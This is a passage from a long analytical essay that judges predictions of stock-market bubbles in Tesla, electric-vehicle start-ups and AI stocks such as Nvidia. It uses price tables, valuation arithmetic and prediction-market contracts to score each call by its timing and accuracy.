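| Chanos, September 2016 | $13 | $11.93 | 9% below | 32 times |
| Einhorn, October 2018 | $17 | $11.93 | 32% below | 24 times |
| Burry, December 2020 | $190 | $108.10 | 43% below | 2.2 times |

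All four calls pass the test of whether Tesla's share price ever fell below its level on the day of the call. A short seller who followed Einhorn's letter and bought back at the low of June 2019 made 32% in eight months. One who waited for Tesla to collapse as Lehman did was losing money again by the end of 2019, and the price has never fallen back to its level at the time of the letter.

In December 2020 Chanos told Bloomberg that he had reduced his position and that it had been painful. It is less clear when Einhorn closed his. In October 2020 his working hypothesis was that the bubble in technology stocks had already peaked on 2 September. Tesla shares traded at about $149 that day and later rose to $410. Burry told CNBC in October 2021 that he was no longer short. The price peaked three weeks later and then fell by almost three quarters, so he was right about the crash but had closed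 his position before it happened. In late 2025, with the price at about $430, he again called Tesla "ridiculously overvalued".

### The losses of 2020

Tesla's share price rose more than eightfold in 2020. The usual estimates of short sellers' losses come from S3 Partners, a firm that tracks short selling. At the end of December it put them at $38 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *Tesla short sellers lost US$38B in 2020 as stock surged*. Three weeks later Mikolajczak (2021), in *Tesla bears suffer record short-sale loss in 2020*, reported a revised total of over $40 billion. S3's managing director said it was the largest yearly loss the firm had seen on any share.

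Institutional Investor puts the loss at $40.1 billion, or 224.8%, which implies that the average bet against Tesla was worth about $18 billion.

The estimate includes paper losses and excludes the short sellers' other investments. Some funds owned Tesla bonds that they could convert into shares, and shorted the shares as a hedge. Their bonds gained value as their short positions lost money, so the net loss was probably smaller than $40 billion, though still very large.

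Many short sellers gave up during the year, and short interest fell from nearly 20% of the shares available for trading to less than 6%, according to Business Insider. Most of the people who had bet on a collapse were therefore gone when the price fell 65% in 2022. Even after that fall, those who had shorted the stock at the end of 2019, at about $28, were still facing a loss, because the lowest closing price was almost four times that.

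### The warning from Research Affiliates

Rob Arnott's investment firm, Research Affiliates, warned about Tesla but did not bet against it, which makes its warnings easier to judge separately from a short seller's problem of staying solvent. In December 2020, Arnott, Kalesnik and Wu (2020), in *Tesla, the Largest-Cap Stock Ever to Enter S&P 500*, applied to Tesla a definition of a bubble that Arnott, Cornell and a colleague had proposed in 2018. Under this definition, which anyone can use before a crash, an asset is in a bubble if only implausible assumptions can justify its price and the buyers who set that price rely on a story instead of a valuation.

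By their arithmetic, Tesla easily met the first condition at $203 a share. It was worth about as much as the world's nine largest carmakers combined, which sold 121 times as many cars. If its sales grew by 50% a year for ten years, they would be 58 times as large. If its profit margin also rose from 6.8% to 10%, its profits would be 85 times as large, which was still not enough to justify the price. The second condition is harder to check, since it depends on what buyers are thinking.

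They also forecast that Tesla, which joined the S&P 500 index on 21 December 2020, would probably do worse than the index over the next year, because very large companies that joined had on average done 7% worse in their first year. In June 2021, only halfway through that year, Kalesnik and his colleagues declared the forecast "right on target". Over the whole year Tesla gained roughly 30% and the index a little under 25%, so the forecast failed.

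Arnott was more careful about dating the crash. In Bloomberg's *Tesla Going in S&P 500 Is What the Smart-Beta Geeks Warned About*, he recalled joking that the bubble would burst on 22 December, the day after Tesla entered the index, and added "Nobody knows".

Arnott, Cornell and Wu (2021) finished the firm's better-known warning, *Big Market Delusion*, on 16 February 2021. It covers the whole electric-car industry, where investors were pricing every company as if all of them would win. Tesla alone was worth $752 billion, or 28 times its yearly sales, which they argued made sense only if it came to dominate the entire car industry. They called such valuations "simply not sustainable over the long term" but gave no time frame. The call price was about $265. The article came out in March, after the shares had dropped, so dating the call from then would make the overshoot larger.

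| Date | Price | Against the call price of $265 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2021 | $410 | 55% above |
| 3 January 2023 | $108 | 59% below |
| 18 July 2023 | $293 | 11% above |
| 22 April 2024 | $142 | 46% below |
| 17 December 2024 | $480 | 81% above |
| 8 April 2025 | $222 | 16% below |
| 16 December 2025 | $490 | 85% above |
| 30 November 2026 | $414 | 56% above |

The lead time to the first peak was almost nine months, the overshoot was 55%, and the drawdown that followed was 74%. If December 2025 counts as the peak, the lead time was almost five years and the overshoot was 85%.

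In January 2023, within weeks of the low, Research Affiliates published "Tesla: Has the Time of Reckoning Come?" The Irish Times suggested that "I told you so" would have been a better title. That was fair at the time. At their lowest, the shares had lost over half their value since the warning, and anyone who had heeded it could buy them back for much less. By mid-February the price had roughly doubled from its low, and in June it passed $265 again.

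The 2021 article made a claim about the long term, and the note appeared less than two years later. Declaring the matter settled then was a mistake, as is using the record price of December 2025 to show that Arnott was wrong all along. The table supports either conclusion, depending on the date chosen for judging the claim. Research Affiliates returned to the question in *The EV Shakeout* (2025), which found that Tesla beat the S&P 500 by 1% a year from 2021 to 2024 but lagged it when measured from the January 2021 peak.

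Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research and probably Tesla's most persistent critic, made a worse mistake when the stock was at its low. On 3 January 2023, the day of the lowest close, Daniel (2023) reported in *Tesla's biggest bear says the company has reached the end* that Johnson forecast a price of $24.33 by the end of the year. This was a timing call because it gave both a price and a date. Tesla ended 2023 at $248, about ten times his figure.

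### From cars to robots

Bulls first explained Tesla's share price by growth in car sales, and for several years they were right. Deliveries rose from 499,000 cars in 2020 to 1.81 million in 2023, then fell to 1.79 million in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025. Xinhua reports that Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, about 2% fewer than a year before.

Tesla's car sales alone can no longer explain its share price. Trainer, Guske and colleagues (2023), at the research firm New Constructs, calculated that to justify a price of $205, Tesla would have to sell 12 million cars in 2031 at an average of $54,000 each, or 37% of the expected world market for electric cars. Tesla now sells fewer than 2 million a year, and its share price is twice as high.

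Bulls reply that they were valuing more than a carmaker. The fund manager Cathie Wood argued in 2020 that Tesla would also be a robotics, artificial intelligence and ride-sharing company. In February of that year she forecast that the shares, then about $50, would reach $467 within five years. They closed above $467 on 17 December 2024, two months before her deadline, but were back below $300 by the end of February 2025. Few of the bears' forecasts did as well. In April 2024, according to MishTalk, she repeated a newer five-year target of $2,000. The shares would have to rise almost fivefold from their current price to reach it.

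Some of the promised businesses now exist. Xinhua reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has 1.74 million active subscriptions, up 67% in a year. It also reports that Tesla has offered rides in Austin, Texas, since September in the Cybercab, a car designed as a driverless taxi. Li (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Tesla has begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, and that its taxis have driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision. The income is still small. If every subscriber paid $100 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $2 billion a year, or 2% of Tesla's revenue.

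The bears mainly complain that the justification keeps changing. Research Affiliates collected some of Musk's statements. In 2019 he expected Tesla's energy business to grow roughly as large as its car business. In 2022 he thought robots might matter more than cars, and by 2024 he was calling Tesla "an AI/robotics company that appears to many to be a car company". In the third quarter of 2026, the energy business brought in $2.9 billion and the car business $20.6 billion, according to Ifeng (2026), another Chinese news site.

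This complaint is only partly fair. Driverless taxis have been part of the story since at least April 2019, when Musk predicted a million of them on the road within about a year. He has since postponed the date without changing the promise, as Tim Draper did with his Bitcoin forecasts. Damodaran (2016) offers a more neutral explanation. When a company's value rests on a story about the future, investors can reasonably believe very different stories, so their valuations vary widely and minor news can move the price a lot.

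### The price in December 2026

Tesla earned 22 cents a share in the third quarter. At that rate, its share price on 30 November was about 470 times annual earnings. Tesla prefers a measure that leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) gives 48 cents a share on that measure, which lowers the multiple to about 215. In April, *After The Bubble Bursts?* (Yapp, 2026) put the multiple at 350. Yapp recalled that, years earlier, his group had struggled to imagine anyone defending a multiple of 200. Earnings are low partly because Tesla is spending heavily on AI and robots, so the multiple would be lower at the same share price if that spending stopped.

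On 7 December Tesla and SpaceX announced that they had abandoned merger talks after failing to agree on a price. *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Tesla had been worth nearly $1.62 trillion at the previous close and SpaceX $1.79 trillion. *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* (Stumpf) reports that Tesla's shares fell 12.5% that day, which would leave the company worth about $1.4 trillion.

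SpaceX knows Tesla well, but it would have paid in its own shares, so its refusal suggests that it found Tesla expensive compared with SpaceX. Both could be overpriced. SpaceX had just reported a quarterly profit of $4.4 billion, more than five times Tesla's, and *SpaceX-Tesla merger talks collapse as valuation gap sinks megadeal* (Almazora, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Tesla's side needed more than $475 a share.

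### Was it a bubble?

Tesla had a bubble by the price definition, with a peak in November 2021. The stock then fell 74% in 14 months, which easily exceeds the threshold of Greenwood and colleagues. The fall doesn't meet the stricter rule of Goetzmann and colleagues, because the price at its low was still almost five times its December 2019 level.

The answer is less clear under the value definition. Even the low of $108 was well above Damodaran's April 2021 estimate of $59. At the end of 2022, after its worst year, Tesla was still worth more than Toyota, General Motors, Stellantis and Ford combined (Fortune, 2022). If the sceptics' valuations were right, the bubble never fully deflated.

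*Making Sense of Tesla's Run-up* tries to explain the tenfold rise in Tesla's share price between December 2019 and April 2021 without valuing the company. Over that period interest rates hardly moved, competitors announced dozens of electric models, and Tesla delivered almost exactly as many cars in 2020 as it had promised. The paper concludes by elimination that the cause must have been a spreading story, which the rising price then seemed to confirm. The method is clever, but it gives little weight to the disappearance of Tesla's bankruptcy risk. It also can't show which of the two prices was wrong, and the 2019 price may have been too low.

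Part of the dispute over Tesla's price disappears if each date is considered separately. Tesla has never paid a dividend, so a buyer's return depends entirely on what the share is worth later. Someone who paid $16.87 in February 2014 and wanted 10% a year needs the share to be worth about $57 today. A sceptic who thinks Tesla is worth only a seventh of its current price can therefore still accept that the 2014 price was reasonable in hindsight.

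Someone who paid $265 in February 2021 would need a share price of about $460 to have earned the same 10% a year, and the shares cost less than that even before the merger failed. A return of 7% a year would require $392, which the price on 30 November barely reached. The price is far above its level at the time of Arnott's warning, but it is not clear that the return was enough to compensate buyers for waiting. Someone who bought at the peak in November 2021 had gained about 1% in five years.

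These calculations still measure worth by today's price or somebody's estimate. A deeper difficulty is that a price can include an unlikely event that has not happened yet. Economists call this the peso problem, and Cornell compared Tesla's situation to it (Cornell, in *Tesla Motors situation has much in common with the Peso problem*). In the early 1970s traders priced the Mexican peso as if a devaluation were coming, and they looked irrational for years until Mexico devalued in 1976. If Tesla in 2014 had a 90% chance of being worth $5 a share and a 10% chance of being worth $125, its fair price would have been $17, close to what buyers paid, even though the most likely outcome was a large loss. Tesla's later success can't show whether the true chance was 10% or 1%.

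Tesla's future profits would be better evidence of whether today's share price is justified than another rise or fall in the shares. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the shares trade at 25 times earnings a decade from now, Tesla would need to earn about $150 billion a year by 2036 to justify its price on 30 November. In the third quarter, it earned profits at an annual rate of about $3 billion.

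## Electric-vehicle start-ups, 2020 to 2025

A small chance of enormous success can justify a high price for one company, so it is hard to prove a critic of Tesla right. This defence is weaker for a whole industry, because companies competing for the same customers can't all win. Arnott, Cornell and Wu relied on this point in the warning they finished in February 2021. How accurate the warning was about Tesla depends on when it is judged, but on Tesla's smaller rivals it is the clearest success among the calls discussed so far.

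### Listing through an empty company

Many of the start-ups had little or nothing to sell when they reached the stock market. Most got there by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), or blank-cheque company. The founders of a SPAC sell shares in an empty shell, usually at $10 each, and put the money in a trust. They then have about two years to find a private business to merge with. Shareholders who dislike the deal can ask for their $10 back, and the business takes over the shell's listing and whatever cash is left in the trust. The founders typically get about a fifth of the shell's shares for almost nothing, but those shares are worthless without a merger, so the founders have a reason to accept a bad deal if they can't find a better one.

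MarketBeat (2021) explains that start-ups merging with a SPAC also felt freer to publish growth projections, whereas companies making an ordinary share offering had to stick to their past performance. This was mainly because American law gave forecasts in a merger some protection from lawsuits but gave none to forecasts in an ordinary offering. The US securities regulator, the SEC, ended this protection for SPACs in 2024, long after the boom.

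Lucid, a Californian maker of luxury electric cars, had not sold any cars when it announced its merger in February 2021. It projected deliveries of 49,000 cars in 2023 and about 250,000 in 2026, but it sold only about 6,000 in 2023. *Lucid Stock Collapses* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that it delivered 2,954 in the third quarter of 2026.

Nikola, which planned to build battery and hydrogen trucks, was one of the first to use this route. In March 2020 it agreed to merge with VectoIQ, a shell company, at a value of $3.3 billion, according to Shen (2020). The D&O Diary (2021) dates the merger to 3 June. Within a week Nikola was briefly worth more than Ford.

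### The big market delusion

Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran, who had valued Tesla together in 2014, called this kind of boom a "big market delusion" in *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020). A large new market, they write, attracts founders who overestimate their chance of conquering it, and the venture capitalists who back them make the same mistake. Investors then price each company by its growth or number of users, without asking what share of the market it would need to justify that price. Any one company may turn out to be worth its price, but as a group they are overpriced.

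Suppose ten companies compete for a market in which the winner will be worth $100 billion and the losers nothing. If each has a 10% chance, each is worth $10 billion. If each company's investors think it has a 30% chance, each costs $30 billion and the group costs $300 billion. Nobody can show that a particular price is wrong, since that company may have a 30% chance, but the ten chances add up to 300%. Someone who sells short 1% of every company collects $3 billion and later buys the shares back for $1 billion, whichever company wins, but someone who shorts only one company loses money if it wins.

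In a summary of *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) suggests betting against a basket of such shares, but warns that there appears to be "no way to time such corrections". The bet still requires patience, because all ten prices could double before they fall.

The argument also needs a good estimate of how much the market will be worth, and Damodaran's own example of online advertising shows how wrong such an estimate can be. He calculated the revenue that each listed company in the business would need in 2025 to justify its share price in August 2015, which came to $523 billion in total. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expected the whole market to reach only $466 billion, so he concluded that the group was overpriced. The market turned out to be much larger. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (formerly Facebook) alone took in over $500 billion from advertising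 in 2025, and Meta had passed, two years early, the $129 billion he thought it needed. By 2019 Damodaran had noticed that any correction was happening "in slow motion".

Cannabis companies fit the theory better. In October 2018, as Canada legalised the drug, the ten largest were worth over $48 billion, more than 20 times their sales. Shares in the industry lost more than half their value in about a year.

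### The sum for January 2021

Arnott and colleagues applied the argument to 37 of the world's largest listed carmakers, eight of which specialised in electric vehicles. The eight were Tesla; the Chinese companies BYD, Nio, XPeng and Li Auto; Nikola; and two small makers of three-wheelers, ElectraMeccanica and Arcimoto.

| | Market value, 31 January 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tesla | $752 billion |
| The other seven electric specialists | $268 billion |
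| All eight | $1,020 billion |
| The 29 traditional carmakers | About $1,100 billion |

The value of the eight specialists had risen by 618% in a year, from about $142 billion. They were now worth almost as much as the 29 traditional carmakers, whose average revenue over the previous three years had been 42 times as large. Investors were therefore paying roughly 39 times as much for a dollar of the specialists' sales as for a dollar of the traditional carmakers' sales. To match the traditional carmakers' ratio of market value to sales without a fall in their own share prices, the specialists would have had to increase their sales about 39-fold, to nearly the combined sales of all 29 traditional carmakers.

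Over the year, 22 of the 29 traditional carmakers had gained value. They should have been losing value if investors expected a few electric-vehicle companies to take over most of the car market, which was possible in theory. Even without Tesla, the electric-vehicle specialists were worth about as much as Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW combined, which sold about 14 million vehicles in 2020.

The comparison assumes that a dollar of sales is worth about the same to an electric-car company as to any other carmaker. That assumption might not hold if software or driverless taxis brought much higher profit margins. Arnott and colleagues considered this possibility for Tesla, but doubted that all its competitors could have the same advantage. They argued that replacing an engine with a motor would not make the car business any less competitive, and compared electric cars with air travel, which transformed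 the world while most airlines failed or merged.

Some of their growth figures exaggerate what shareholders gained. They write that $100 invested in Nikola grew by 2,800% over the year. The company's market value grew by roughly that much, from about $300 million as a shell to about $9 billion as a truck maker, but its shares rose only from about $10 to $23, so $100 became about $230. The 618% figure is probably inflated in a similar way, because XPeng and Li Auto listed only in the summer of 2020. These problems don't affect the comparison of values in January 2021, which is more important to the argument.

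### What became of the start-ups

Arnott and colleagues expected many companies to fail and the industry's total value to fall, but did not say when. Most of the famous failures were not among the eight companies they studied. They left out Fisker for lack of data, mentioned Lucid only as a recent example, and could not include Rivian because it had not yet listed. But they wrote that investors were pricing virtually every electric carmaker as a winner, so it seems fair to test their warning on these companies too. The peak values below are rounded.

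| Company | Peak value | Date of peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola | $29 billion | June 2020 | Bankrupt in February 2025 |
| Canoo | $5 billion | December 2020 | Bankrupt in January 2025 |
| Lordstown | $5 billion | February 2021 | Bankrupt in June 2023 |
| Fisker | $8 billion | March 2021 | Bankrupt in June 2024 |
| Lucid | $90 billion | November 2021 | Worth about $1.1 billion in November 2026 |
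| Rivian | Over $140 billion | November 2021 | Worth roughly $20 billion in November 2026 |

The warning was right about the direction of all six companies, but its timing varied. Nikola had already lost about 70% of its peak value by then, so identifying that boom took little foresight. The warning came within weeks of the peak for Lordstown and Fisker, and about nine months early for Lucid. In late February 2021, investors expected Lucid to be worth $56 billion after its merger. By November it was worth about 60% more than that, which meant large losses for anyone who had sold it short at the February price and still held the position.

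Rivian, a maker of electric pickup trucks backed by Amazon and Ford, went public at $78 a share on 10 November 2021, eight months after the article came out. The shares rose 67% within days, and Rivian replaced Lucid as the most valuable US company with no revenue, according to Al Jazeera's *Rivian is now biggest US company by market value with no revenue* (2021). XTB's *Rivian becomes the second most valuable US automaker* (2021) reports that on 16 November Rivian overtook Volkswagen to become the world's third most valuable carmaker, behind Tesla and Toyota. Rivian went public through an ordinary share offering rather than a SPAC, so loose rules on projections can't fully explain the boom.

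That day's closing price of $172.01 is still Rivian's record, as ProfitBridge's *Rivian Automotive* (2026) shows. The shares cost $13.53 on 2 November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rivian Surges 6% in One Session* (2026). This is 92% below the record and 83% below the offer price. Rivian's total value has fallen less than its share price because it has issued new shares to raise money.

Lucid and Rivian have survived partly because they have rich backers. Volkswagen promised Rivian $5.8 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has supported Lucid for years, and McIntyre reports another Saudi loan of $1.75 billion. Lucid lost $830 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $280,000 for each car it delivered. In July its shares fell by as much as 40% in a day after a report that advisers were considering bankruptcy or a sale to private owners. Popa (2026), in *Lucid shares plunged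 40% on a bankruptcy rumour from an EV blog*, writes that Lucid denied the report and the shares closed 16% down at $4.62. By 17 November they had dropped to $2.80. Adjusted for a 2025 merger of every ten shares into one, they have lost more than 99% of their value since November 2021.

### Scoring the whole group

*The EV Shakeout*, a 2025 review by Arnott's own firm, Research Affiliates, gives the fullest account of the group's performance. With December 2020 set at 100, shares in the specialists, excluding Tesla, peaked at about 140 in early 2021 and fell to about 40 by the end of 2024, a drawdown of roughly 71%. The firm dates the top of the boom to January 2021, so its warning came within weeks of the peak. A short seller who had acted on the same argument in December would have been down 40% before eventually making 60%.

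The Irish Times reported that an earlier count by the same firm, in January 2023, found 18 electric-vehicle companies that had listed since mid-2020. Of these, 17 had fallen below their offer price, and the median loss among the 17 was 87%.

Research Affiliates was judging its own prediction, which it called "prescient". It also had a commercial interest, since it designs funds that weight companies by measures such as sales instead of market value, and its review recommends this method. Weighted by sales, the same group would have been worth nearly 110 at the end of 2024 instead of 40, but this is probably because BYD's sales were so much larger than those of the others. An ordinary fund tracking the S&P 500 would have reached 166.

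The review also contains some careless errors. It gives the number of specialists besides Tesla in the 2021 study as eight, when there were seven, and Nikola's price as over 2,200 times its sales, when the study's figure is 22,000. These errors hardly matter, because the losses are large and the bankruptcies are public.

The treatment of Tesla matters much more. Tesla made up about three quarters of the trillion dollars that Arnott and colleagues called unsustainable, and it alone is now worth more than all eight companies were then. Their forecast that the total would shrink came true in 2022 but is wrong at today's prices. The review gives results with and without Tesla because Musk himself says it isn't really a car company. Leaving Tesla out is a reasonable way to study the start-ups, but a critic could object that it excludes the most successful company after its success was known.

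The bubble call still succeeds if every company is given equal weight. Research Affiliates calculates that an investor who put the same amount into each electric-vehicle specialist, including Tesla, had nearly 80% less money at the end of 2024 than one who bought the S&P 500. Since the S&P 500 had returned 66%, the first investor must have lost about two thirds of their money.

Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the losses. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made it harder for companies without profits to raise cash. The specialists as a group had peaked more than a year before the first increase, so rates can't explain why the fall began. But higher rates may well have determined when the start-ups ran out of money, and Lucid and Rivian peaked just as investors were starting to expect the increases. Companies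 with low price-to-sales ratios, mostly traditional carmakers, faced the same rates and gained 13% on average between 2021 and 2024. That supports the argument about valuation, though these companies could also fund themselves from profits.

### The report on Nikola

Five months before Arnott's warning, the short seller Hindenburg Research had made a different kind of argument against Nikola. Its report *Nikola*, published on 10 September 2020, two days after General Motors agreed to take an 11% stake in the company, called Nikola an "intricate fraud". Hindenburg disclosed that it had sold the shares short.

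Hindenburg based the accusation on recorded phone calls, text messages, emails and photographs. Nikola had published a video of its truck driving along a road, but Hindenburg found that the company had towed the truck to the top of a hill and filmed it rolling down. Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, had claimed that five trucks were coming off an assembly line in Germany, but the manufacturing partner said it had not built any. In another video, Nikola covered the supplier's label on a part with masking tape and presented the part as its own. Milton had also taken out $70 million around the time of the listing and shortened the period before he could sell more shares from a year to 180 days.

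Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. In December 2021 it agreed to pay $125 million to settle fraud charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that Milton had misled investors about matters including the company's technology, hydrogen production and truck orders (*Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges*, 2021). A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

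Nikola's shares traded at about $42 before Hindenburg's report and never returned to that price. They were down 10.2% at $38.06 on the afternoon of the report, according to a news story archived by CIMPLE. On the day of the settlement they opened at $9.41, according to FilingSearch's *Nikola agrees to pay $125 million to settle fraud charges by SEC*. Someone who sold them short only after reading the report could have made 75% in 15 months.

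The Hindenburg report was easier to test than a valuation, because a truck that could drive uphill would have refuted part of it. The report also gave investors new information on a day Hindenburg chose, so it helped to start the fall it predicted. A valuation seldom affects timing in this way. Arnott and colleagues used share prices and sales figures that anyone could look up, and investors had no particular reason to act on them in February rather than November.

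Evidence about one company was of little use in judging the others. Many electric-car shares kept rising for months after Hindenburg's report on Nikola, and a short seller using the same method would have needed a new investigation for each company, like the one Hindenburg published on Lordstown in March 2021. The argument about the whole industry did not depend on any founder being dishonest.

### Right about the cars

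The optimists were right that people would buy electric cars. Arnott and colleagues put worldwide sales at 3.25 million in 2020, up 43% from 2019. Counting plug-in hybrids, sales reached about 17 million in 2024 and over 20 million in 2025. Despite this growth, the shares of most of the new companies collapsed.

Much of the growth went to Chinese manufacturers and to established carmakers. Competition in China was so fierce that the leading companies tried and failed to end their price war in 2023. BYD sold about 2.3 million fully electric cars in 2025, more than Tesla. Apart from Tesla, BYD was the only specialist in the 2021 study that would have left an investor with at least half as much as an S&P 500 fund by the end of 2024. It was also the only specialist in the study valued at less than ten times its annual sales at the start of 2021.

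## Calls that AI stocks are a bubble, 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows yet how the boom in AI stocks will end, but several warnings about it are now old enough to judge. Many of them concern Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI. Unlike Nikola and Lucid, which had almost nothing to sell when their shares peaked, Nvidia is one of the most profitable companies in the world. Its shares peaked at $243.37, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (2026) reports that they set this record on 6 October 2026 and closed 48% lower, at $125.53, on 20 November. They traded at $139.08 on the afternoon of 4 December, according to Ivanov's *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts* (2026).

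### Five calls

For calls about AI stocks in general, the table uses the Nasdaq 100, an index in which large technology companies have most of the weight. Nvidia's 2023 price is adjusted for its ten-for-one stock split in 2024.

| Call | Asset | At the call | Early October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Change since the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Arnott, September 2023 | Nvidia | About $45 | $243 | $126 | $139 | 3 times as high |
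| Arnott, March 2025 | Nvidia | About $115 | $243 | $126 | $139 | 21% above |
| Bank of England, 8 October 2025 | Nasdaq 100 | 25,137 | 30,928 | 25,238 | 26,993 | 7% above |
| Michael Burry, 3 November 2025 | Nvidia | $207 | $243 | $126 | $139 | 33% below |
| Ray Dalio, 20 November 2025 | Nasdaq 100 | 24,054 | 30,928 | 25,238 | 26,993 | 12% above |

In September 2023, Arnott applied his argument about the big market delusion to Nvidia, which he thought was a great company at far too high a price. The share price rose more than fivefold over the next three years. He was still warning about Nvidia in March 2025. The shares fell to $94 the next month during a general panic over President Trump's tariffs, but by October 2026 they had risen to more than two and a half times that price. Even the 48% fall did not bring them back to their price at either warning.

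The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. It gave no date or size for a correction. The committee's job is to make sure that banks could survive a crash, which doesn't require predicting one. Thirteen months later the Nasdaq 100 was only 0.4% above its level on the day of the warning, so an investor who had sold and put the money in a savings account was slightly ahead, but two weeks after that the investor was behind again.

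Burry, who had bet against Tesla in 2021, reported put options on 1 million Nvidia shares and 5 million shares in Palantir, a data-analysis company. Newspapers again quoted the value of the underlying shares, about $1.1 billion. Burry replied that the Palantir options had cost him $9.2 million and let him sell at $50 in 2027. Palantir then traded at about $207, so the options would be worth exercising only if the share price fell by more than three quarters.

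His Nvidia call has the best score in the table, with an overshoot of 18%, a lead time of eleven months and a share price now well below its level when he made the call. But he is behind on an earlier call. He had reported Nvidia puts at the end of March 2025, when the shares cost $108, and no longer reported them three months later. Whether he made money on either call depends on the terms of the options and when he sold them.

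Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, told CNBC that the market was in bubble territory but that this alone was no reason to sell. He argued that a bubble bursts only when something triggers it, such as tighter monetary policy or a sudden need for cash, and he saw no such trigger yet. The Federal Reserve has since begun raising interest rates, so one of his triggers is now present. His advice was good for investors who owned the whole index, but those who owned only Nvidia have lost 23% since the interview. Dalio also expected poor returns over the following ten years, which nobody can check until 2035.

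None of the five gave a deadline for a fall. The consultancy Capital Economics came closer to giving one in June 2026, when it forecast that the S&P 500 would climb to 8,250 by the end of the year and then collapse by 21%, as Fortune (2026) reports. The index fell 11%, from 7,824 on 9 October to 6,955 on 20 November, so the fall came earlier and from a lower level than the firm expected, and was about half as large. The firm can still be right about a collapse in 2027, but the index has not reached the 8,250 that the firm expected first.

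### Turning "the bubble will burst" into a bet

A forecast like this needs a rule for deciding who was right, and such a rule is hard to write. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question that a user proposed in March 2025, defined a burst as a fall of at least 30% in shares "such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had no publicly traded shares at the time. The question also set no starting point for the fall. By early April 2025, Nvidia had fallen 37% from its January 2025 record, enough to count as a burst. The fall from its October 2026 record came too late to count, as it was still less than 27% on 9 November, six days after the elections, and passed 30% within the next two weeks.

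Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, opened a more careful contract in November 2025. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* pays out if at least three of these six events happen:

- Nvidia closes 50% below its record.
- SOXX, a fund that holds semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
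- The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, falls to $1 an hour or less for five days running.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro, all of them suppliers of AI hardware, closes 50% below its record.

Anyone can check each of these without deciding what AI is worth, but the contract's rules are ambiguous. They don't make clear whether a fall from before trading opened counts, and Super Micro had already lost about 70% of its peak value by then. They also require the events to occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean several things.

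A winning share in a prediction market pays $1, so its price implies a probability. *Lessons from Three Tech Bubble Bursts* (Sun, 2025) reports that prices in early December 2025 implied a 15% chance of a burst by March 2026 and a 40% chance by the end of 2026. March passed without one. The implied chance of a burst by the end of the year was 20% in mid-June and 6% on 10 October, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Much of this decline came from the shorter time left. If the monthly risk had stayed at its December 2025 level, the chance would still have fallen to about 10% by 10 October. Traders had therefore become more confident that no burst would come that year, but less so than the drop from 40% to 6% suggests.

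Traders had little money at risk, although 24/7 Wall St. thought the 6% carried weight because the dollars were real. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* counted 235 traders in June, with about $85,000 in open bets. Nvidia's shares had also begun to fall four days before that 6%, and the fall took them to within $4 of the contract's threshold.

Nvidia has not fallen to that threshold, about $121.70, although its 48% fall is already a crash by the standard of Greenwood and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in business, and nobody has bought OpenAI. With less than four weeks to go, the contract can therefore pay out only if the other three events all count, or if two of them do and Nvidia falls by another eighth. Three of the six events are falls in chip-related shares, which tend to drop together, so a bad month for chipmakers could settle the bet even if AI companies were thriving.

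Two members of an online forum bet on a crash defined by revenue rather than share prices. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that a crash would happen by the end of 2026, which implies a one in six chance. The bet required two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre sales fell below $8.5 billion. Investors' moods don't affect these figures, but the bet would also miss a stock market crash that left sales intact. Remmelt has almost certainly lost. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue for its latest quarter was 103% higher than a year before, which puts that quarter's revenue at about $116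 billion.

### The argument at the October peak

Technology stocks were at record highs in early October 2026, and *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) appeared one day after Nvidia's peak. The timing is not impressive, because many similar headlines had appeared in the previous three years.

Bears worried mainly about debt. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, had borrowed heavily, and in October its shares tumbled while the cost of insuring its debt against default jumped. Interest rates had reached their highest level in more than twenty years. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Gartner estimate that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030, or $1.7 trillion a year if spread over five years, to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

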